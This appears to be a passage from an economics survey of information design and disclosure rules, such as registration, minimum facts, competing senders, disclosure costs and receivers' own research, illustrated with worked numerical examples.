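*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) studies a rule like the second one, called *continuous disclosure*. The seller can leave out the end of his record but can't skip a bad result in the middle. To make the buyer 94% sure, he needs a record in which passes are two ahead of fails. By Kerridge's bound, at most one worn gearbox in 16 will give him such a record, however many inspections he orders. If the receiver reasons correctly, the rule reduces a long series of private tests to a single choice of test,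 which the seller can't repeat.

Reporting everything also brings the beliefs of careful and careless readers closer together. Suppose three of the ten garages pass the car, and the seller shows only those three results. A buyer who takes them at face value is 98% sure that the gearbox is sound. A buyer who knows that the other seven garages failed the car puts the probability at 0.4%. If the seller shows all ten results, both buyers put it at 0.4%.

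### Registering tests in advance

A register shows receivers which tests a sender has run, even if he doesn't disclose the results. For rational receivers, this may be enough. Arieli and Stewart point out that a sender who can prove his result does as well as under commitment if everyone can see which test he chose. He then has to disclose the result, because receivers would treat silence as the worst result.

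Extra trials hurt the drug company only because the doctor didn't know how many trials it could run. So registration mainly helps senders whom nobody would otherwise believe.

A register of tests may not change receivers' beliefs at all. In Arieli and Stewart's model, the buyer's belief ends up at 0 or 0.75 with or without a register, but the seller chooses a different test. If he can run only one, registered test, he uses a test that passes a third of bad products. If he can secretly run ten tests on average, with the same chance of being able to run another after each one, he uses a test that passes only about 5% of bad products.

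With the register, the seller runs a single, much weaker test but no longer repeats it until it passes, so a pass is now the result of one test, as it appears to be. A regulator who looked only at the strength of each test might conclude that the register had made sellers careless.

Registration fails when receivers don't check the register or don't draw the right conclusion from a missing result. In Farina and colleagues' study, receivers were too lenient when the sender withheld evidence, even though they knew exactly how much evidence the sender had. This is a reason to require senders to report their results as well as register their tests. When receivers are rational, registration mainly changes which tests senders run. It makes other receivers' beliefs more accurate only if someone reads the register for them.

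### Requiring a minimum number of facts

Some rules force a sender to back his case with evidence but let him pick the evidence. Antić and Chakraborty (2024), in *Selected Facts*, study a sender who commits in advance to how he will choose his facts. In one example, he wants a legislator to pass a bill that affects three citizens. He knows which citizens it would help or hurt, and he must prove this for a fixed number of them.

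The legislator gains 2 if the bill helps all three and 1 if it helps two. She loses 1 if it helps only one and 2 if it helps nobody. The bill helps all three with probability 1/6 and nobody with probability 1/6, and each of the other six combinations has probability 1/9. She is therefore indifferent at the start, and we assume that she passes the bill when indifferent.

If the sender has to reveal one fact, he can still get the bill passed every time. When the bill helps only one citizen, he names that citizen, and when it helps everyone, he names one of the three at random. If the legislator hears that citizen 1 benefits, she puts the probability at 1/3 that everyone does and at 2/3 that nobody else does. She gains 2 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so she is indifferent and passes the bill. When the bill hurts only one citizen, the sender names that citizen, and when it hurts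 everyone, he also names one citizen who is hurt. Hearing that a citizen benefits therefore lowers the legislator's probability that most citizens do from 1/2 to 1/3, while hearing that a citizen suffers raises it to 2/3.

| Facts he must reveal | Her belief that most citizens benefit | Variance of that belief | How often the bill passes | Her average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
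| 1 | 1/3 or 2/3 | 0.028 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/2 or 1 | 0.083 | 83% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.67 |

Requiring the sender to reveal one fact changes the legislator's beliefs but doesn't improve her decision. If he must reveal two, he can no longer make a bill that hurts everyone look good, because no good bill hurts two citizens. In an earlier draft of *Selected Facts*, Antic and Chakraborty (2022) set a minimum number of facts the sender must reveal and note that raising it makes it harder for him to get every decision he wants. The later version shows that letting him reveal more than the minimum makes no difference.

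Who chooses the facts can matter as much as how many are disclosed. In another of Antić and Chakraborty's examples, all eight combinations are equally likely, and the legislator cares more about citizen 3 than about the other two. She gains 0.75 on average if she passes every bill. If the sender can pick any one fact to disclose, he gets every bill passed, so she still gains only 0.75. She gains 1 if she insists on hearing about citizen 1 and 1.25 if she insists on hearing about citizen 3. Knowing everything would give her 1.5. To choose the best question, she needs to know which bills the sender wants to pass, but not how badly he wants each one.

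Antić and Chakraborty prove that fixing the topic in advance is always best for the receiver when the state consists of several separate aspects that can occur in any combination and the sender has to reveal a set number of them. Otherwise, leaving the sender some choice can be better for her. In their example, a proposal has two scores from 0 to 3, at least one of which is always 2 or higher, and the sender and receiver disagree about the proposal in five cases. The sender gets his way in all five if he can report either score, and in three if she always asks for the same score. He gets his way in only two if she lets him report either score as long as it is at least 2.

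### Making messages public

If receivers share a prior and understand the source in the same way, requiring every message to be public prevents their beliefs from diverging. Without this rule, if the shared prior is 0.5, a sender can keep two receivers' beliefs 0.5 apart by telling one the truth and the other nothing.

The rule doesn't make anyone better informed. A sender who only wants to drive the two receivers apart gains nothing from a public message, so he may as well stay silent. The receiver who would have learned the truth then stays at 0.5 too, and the two agree because neither has learned anything.

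The rule can also fail when priors differ. Suppose a public message is $L$ times as likely if the gearbox is sound as if it is worn. The gap between Nora, who starts at 0.5, and Omar, who starts at 0.1, becomes

$$\frac{L}{L+1} - \frac{L}{L+9}.$$

The gap between Nora's and Omar's beliefs starts at 0.4 when $L$ is 1, peaks at 0.5 when $L$ is 3, and returns to 0.4 when $L$ is 9, so moderately good news widens the gap and very good news narrows it. If a garage is right more than 90% of the time, both a pass and a fail bring Nora and Omar closer together. A regulator who wants them to agree should therefore consider how strong public evidence is, because allowing only weak evidence out of caution may push them apart.

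Stronger reports may not help either if Nora and Omar disagree about which garage to trust. Conflicting reports moved their beliefs further apart even though one garage was always right.

### Letting rivals speak

A legislator can let a sender's opponents speak too, instead of regulating what the sender says. Suppose the judge also hears from a defence lawyer, who wants acquittals as much as the prosecutor wants convictions and can add any test she likes. If a "guilty" report leaves the judge believing that the probability of guilt is 0.5, the defence gains by revealing the truth, because half of these defendants are innocent. If the judge's belief is above 0 but below 0.5, the prosecutor gains by revealing the truth, because some of these defendants are guilty. So one side gains by revealing more unless the judge is already certain.

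This argument assumes that either side can add information to what the judge already has. Gentzkow and Kamenica call such a setting *Blackwell-connected*. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) defines this as a setting where each sender can, on his own, bring about any outcome in which the receiver knows more. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), Gentzkow and Kamenica compare rival senders with colluding ones and give a necessary and sufficient condition on the available information for competition to reveal more in a broad class of settings.

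Being Blackwell-connected is demanding because the defence must be able to correlate her test result with the prosecutor's, which two laboratories working separately can't do. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, therefore study opponents whose tests are independent given the facts. They find that, for almost all preferences, every equilibrium still fully reveals the state.

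Suppose the prosecutor uses his best test, which reports "guilty" for 300 guilty and 300 innocent defendants. The defence can respond with a test that conclusively proves guilt for 1% of guilty defendants and finds nothing for anyone else. Of the 600 defendants reported as guilty, 3 now face conclusive proof. The other 597 are 297 guilty and 300 innocent people, so the judge's belief in their guilt is just below 0.5 and she acquits all 597. The prosecutor's conviction rate falls from 60% to 0.3%.

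He would then make his own test more accurate, and the defence would look for another way to gain. Either side can always reveal the truth, which gives a conviction rate of 30%. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the conviction rate must be exactly 30% in any equilibrium. Ravindran and Cui show that if any doubt remains, one side can do better than this by using a test with a rare but very strong result, like the 1% test. The argument works with any number of senders, as long as at least two want different verdicts.

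There are two main exceptions. The first is when both senders' payoffs change in proportion to the receiver's belief. Her belief averages to the prior whatever they do, so neither has a reason to run tests. The second is when the senders have very few tests to choose from, in which case competition can even reduce what the receiver learns. A single type of test is usually enough, though, if each sender can repeat it as often as it likes, as when two companies decide how many patients to enrol in their own trials.

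Similar results hold when rival senders conduct one inquiry together. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) models a case in which information about a yes-or-no question keeps arriving until every sender agrees to stop. Adding senders, or making their interests less alike, leads them to reveal more.

Competition of this kind improves accuracy and removes divergence by making beliefs as dispersed as possible. Hearing both sides should therefore make a jury's beliefs more extreme rather than more moderate. Perego and Yuksel's outlets drove readers' opinions apart because each reader followed only one outlet, whereas the judge hears everyone.

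### When speaking costs money

In these models, senders design their own tests. But senders often already have evidence and decide only whether to show it, and in that case a rival may not change what they do. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies senders who may or may not have evidence and whose payoffs are proportional to the receiver's belief.

Suppose a drug works with probability 0.5, and two salesmen each want a doctor's belief that it works to be high. Each salesman has a study half the time, and the belief a study justifies is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Showing a study costs $c$. Let $t$ be the belief justified by the weakest study a salesman would show, and let $e$ be the doctor's belief after one salesman stays silent and before she hears from the other.

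The other salesman's message will raise her belief more, on average, if the drug works than if it doesn't. Call the difference $D$. It is 0 if he never shows anything and 1 if he reveals the truth. The first salesman and the doctor disagree only about how likely the drug is to work, so if he hides a study that justifies $t$, he expects her belief to end up at $e + (t-e)D$. If he shows it, he expects $t$ and pays $c$. He is indifferent when

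$$t - e = \frac{c}{1-D}.$$

If showing a study is free, $t$ equals $e$ for every value of $D$, so a salesman's rival has no effect on which studies he shows, although the doctor still gains from hearing both of them. If showing a study is costly, a more informative rival makes him hide more. He knows that his silence leaves the doctor too pessimistic, and he can rely on his rival to correct some of this at no cost to himself. If $c$ is negative, meaning that hiding a study costs more than showing it, his silence leaves her too optimistic. He expects his rival to correct that too, so a more informative rival makes him show more.

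| Cost | A lone salesman hides studies that justify less than | The same, with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to show a study | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 to hide a study | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The effect is small here, but it can be large enough to make the receiver worse off, even if the rival wants the opposite. In Kartik and colleagues' example, each sender has evidence with probability 0.8, and it justifies a belief of 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. Showing it lowers the sender's payoff by 0.36. A lone sender who wants a high belief shows evidence for 0.7, because his payoff is then 0.34, and silence would leave the receiver's belief at 0.307. If he faces an opponent who shows conclusive evidence against him, he expects slightly more, 0.341, from hiding it, so he stays silent. In the only equilibrium, both senders show conclusive evidence and nothing else.

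| | One sender | Two opposed senders |
|---|---|---|
| How often the receiver is certain | 12% | 24% |
| Her belief otherwise | 0.31 or 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Variance of her belief | 0.0636 | 0.06 |
| Her average loss (squared error) | 0.1864 | 0.19 |

With two senders, the receiver's beliefs are more extreme if we count how often she is certain, because this happens twice as often, but slightly less extreme if we measure their overall spread. She is also slightly worse off on average.

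Lowering the cost of disclosure can also hurt the receiver. If the cost in this example is 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which she does as well as she would with one sender. A subsidy that lowered the cost to 0.36 would eliminate that equilibrium.

A legal duty to disclose makes hiding evidence costly, as long as someone punishes concealment. In January 2015, for example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Kartik and colleagues find that under such a duty, extra senders always help the receiver, because they bring information and make the other senders disclose more. The order of reforms therefore matters, since adding senders reliably helps where hiding evidence is costly but can backfire where preparing it is costly, as in litigation.

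These results assume that senders' evidence is independent given the facts. If, instead, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both have the same laboratory report whenever they have anything, each discloses less than they would alone, even when disclosure is free. When both are silent, the judge suspects that either could be hiding the report, which makes each lawyer's silence look less like an admission.

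### Making it cheaper to check

A regulator can also help receivers do their own research. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) study a sender who commits to a test and a receiver who can then pay for further research before she acts. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which she does no research, because the sender can first tell her whatever she would have found out, without making himself worse off.

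The threat of research still changes what he tells her. Suppose the judge can investigate on her own, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty she removes, which Matysková and Montes measure by its entropy. Each correct verdict is worth 1 to her. At a belief of 0.5 she would now investigate before deciding, so the prosecutor has to raise her belief far enough that she convicts at once:

| Cost of becoming certain, starting from 0.5 | Her belief after "guilty" | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Variance of her belief |
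|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can't investigate | 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 0.06 |
| 1.39 | 0.62 | 48% | 82% | 0.097 |
| 0.69 | 0.73 | 41% | 89% | 0.129 |
| 0.35 | 0.88 | 34% | 96% | 0.174 |

The judge's beliefs become more dispersed and more accurate, although she never spends anything. When she only demanded stronger proof, she gained nothing by her own standards, because the prosecutor left her indifferent between convicting and acquitting whenever she convicted. Here, she strictly prefers to convict by the time he stops.

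Matysková and Montes show that making research easier for the receiver never helps the sender. It also never hurts the receiver when there are two states and two actions and the sender gains from persuasion, but it can when there are more actions.

Suppose a minister must decide whether to loosen or tighten spending, by up to two steps in either direction. Each direction is equally likely to be the right one. The minister wants to go two steps in the right direction, while her adviser wants to go only one, and each of them loses the square of the distance from the policy they want. If the adviser told her the truth, she would go too far for his taste. So he tells her just enough that she takes one step:

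| Cost of becoming certain, starting from 0.5 | Her possible beliefs | Her average loss | Variance of her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't check | 0.125 or 0.875 | 2.00 | 0.141 |
| 10.4 | 0.16 or 0.84 | 2.25 | 0.118 |
| 6.9 | 0.17 or 0.83 | 2.38 | 0.107 |
| 4.2 | 0.21 or 0.79 | 2.67 | 0.085 |
| Less than about 4.2 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

As checking gets easier, a minister who is already fairly confident becomes more tempted to look further and then take two steps. The adviser prevents this by telling her less. She never checks, so she is less informed and makes worse decisions. Once checking is easy enough, he can't keep her at one step whatever he says, so he tells her everything. A regulator would therefore hurt her by making checking slightly easier, but would remove her loss entirely by making it much easier. If the minister were the cautious one and the adviser wanted two steps,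 he would always tell her the truth, however easy or hard it was to check.

The kind of check the receiver can make also matters. Matysková and Montes assume that the minister can research as much or as little as she likes. According to them, Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier found that a receiver who can only buy one standard test for a fixed fee may do worse when that test is better, even with two states and two actions, because the sender can exploit the fact that the test can't be adjusted.

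Free outside information can also hurt a receiver if the sender has to pay to show his evidence. He expects the outside source to correct some of the pessimism his silence causes, so he hides more. Kartik and colleagues note that the receiver may prefer to commit to ignoring that source. But their 2019 paper shows that both sides gain from better outside information when the sender can falsify his evidence at a cost. Lying becomes less worthwhile because the receiver is more likely to find out the truth, so the sender wastes less on falsification and reveals more.
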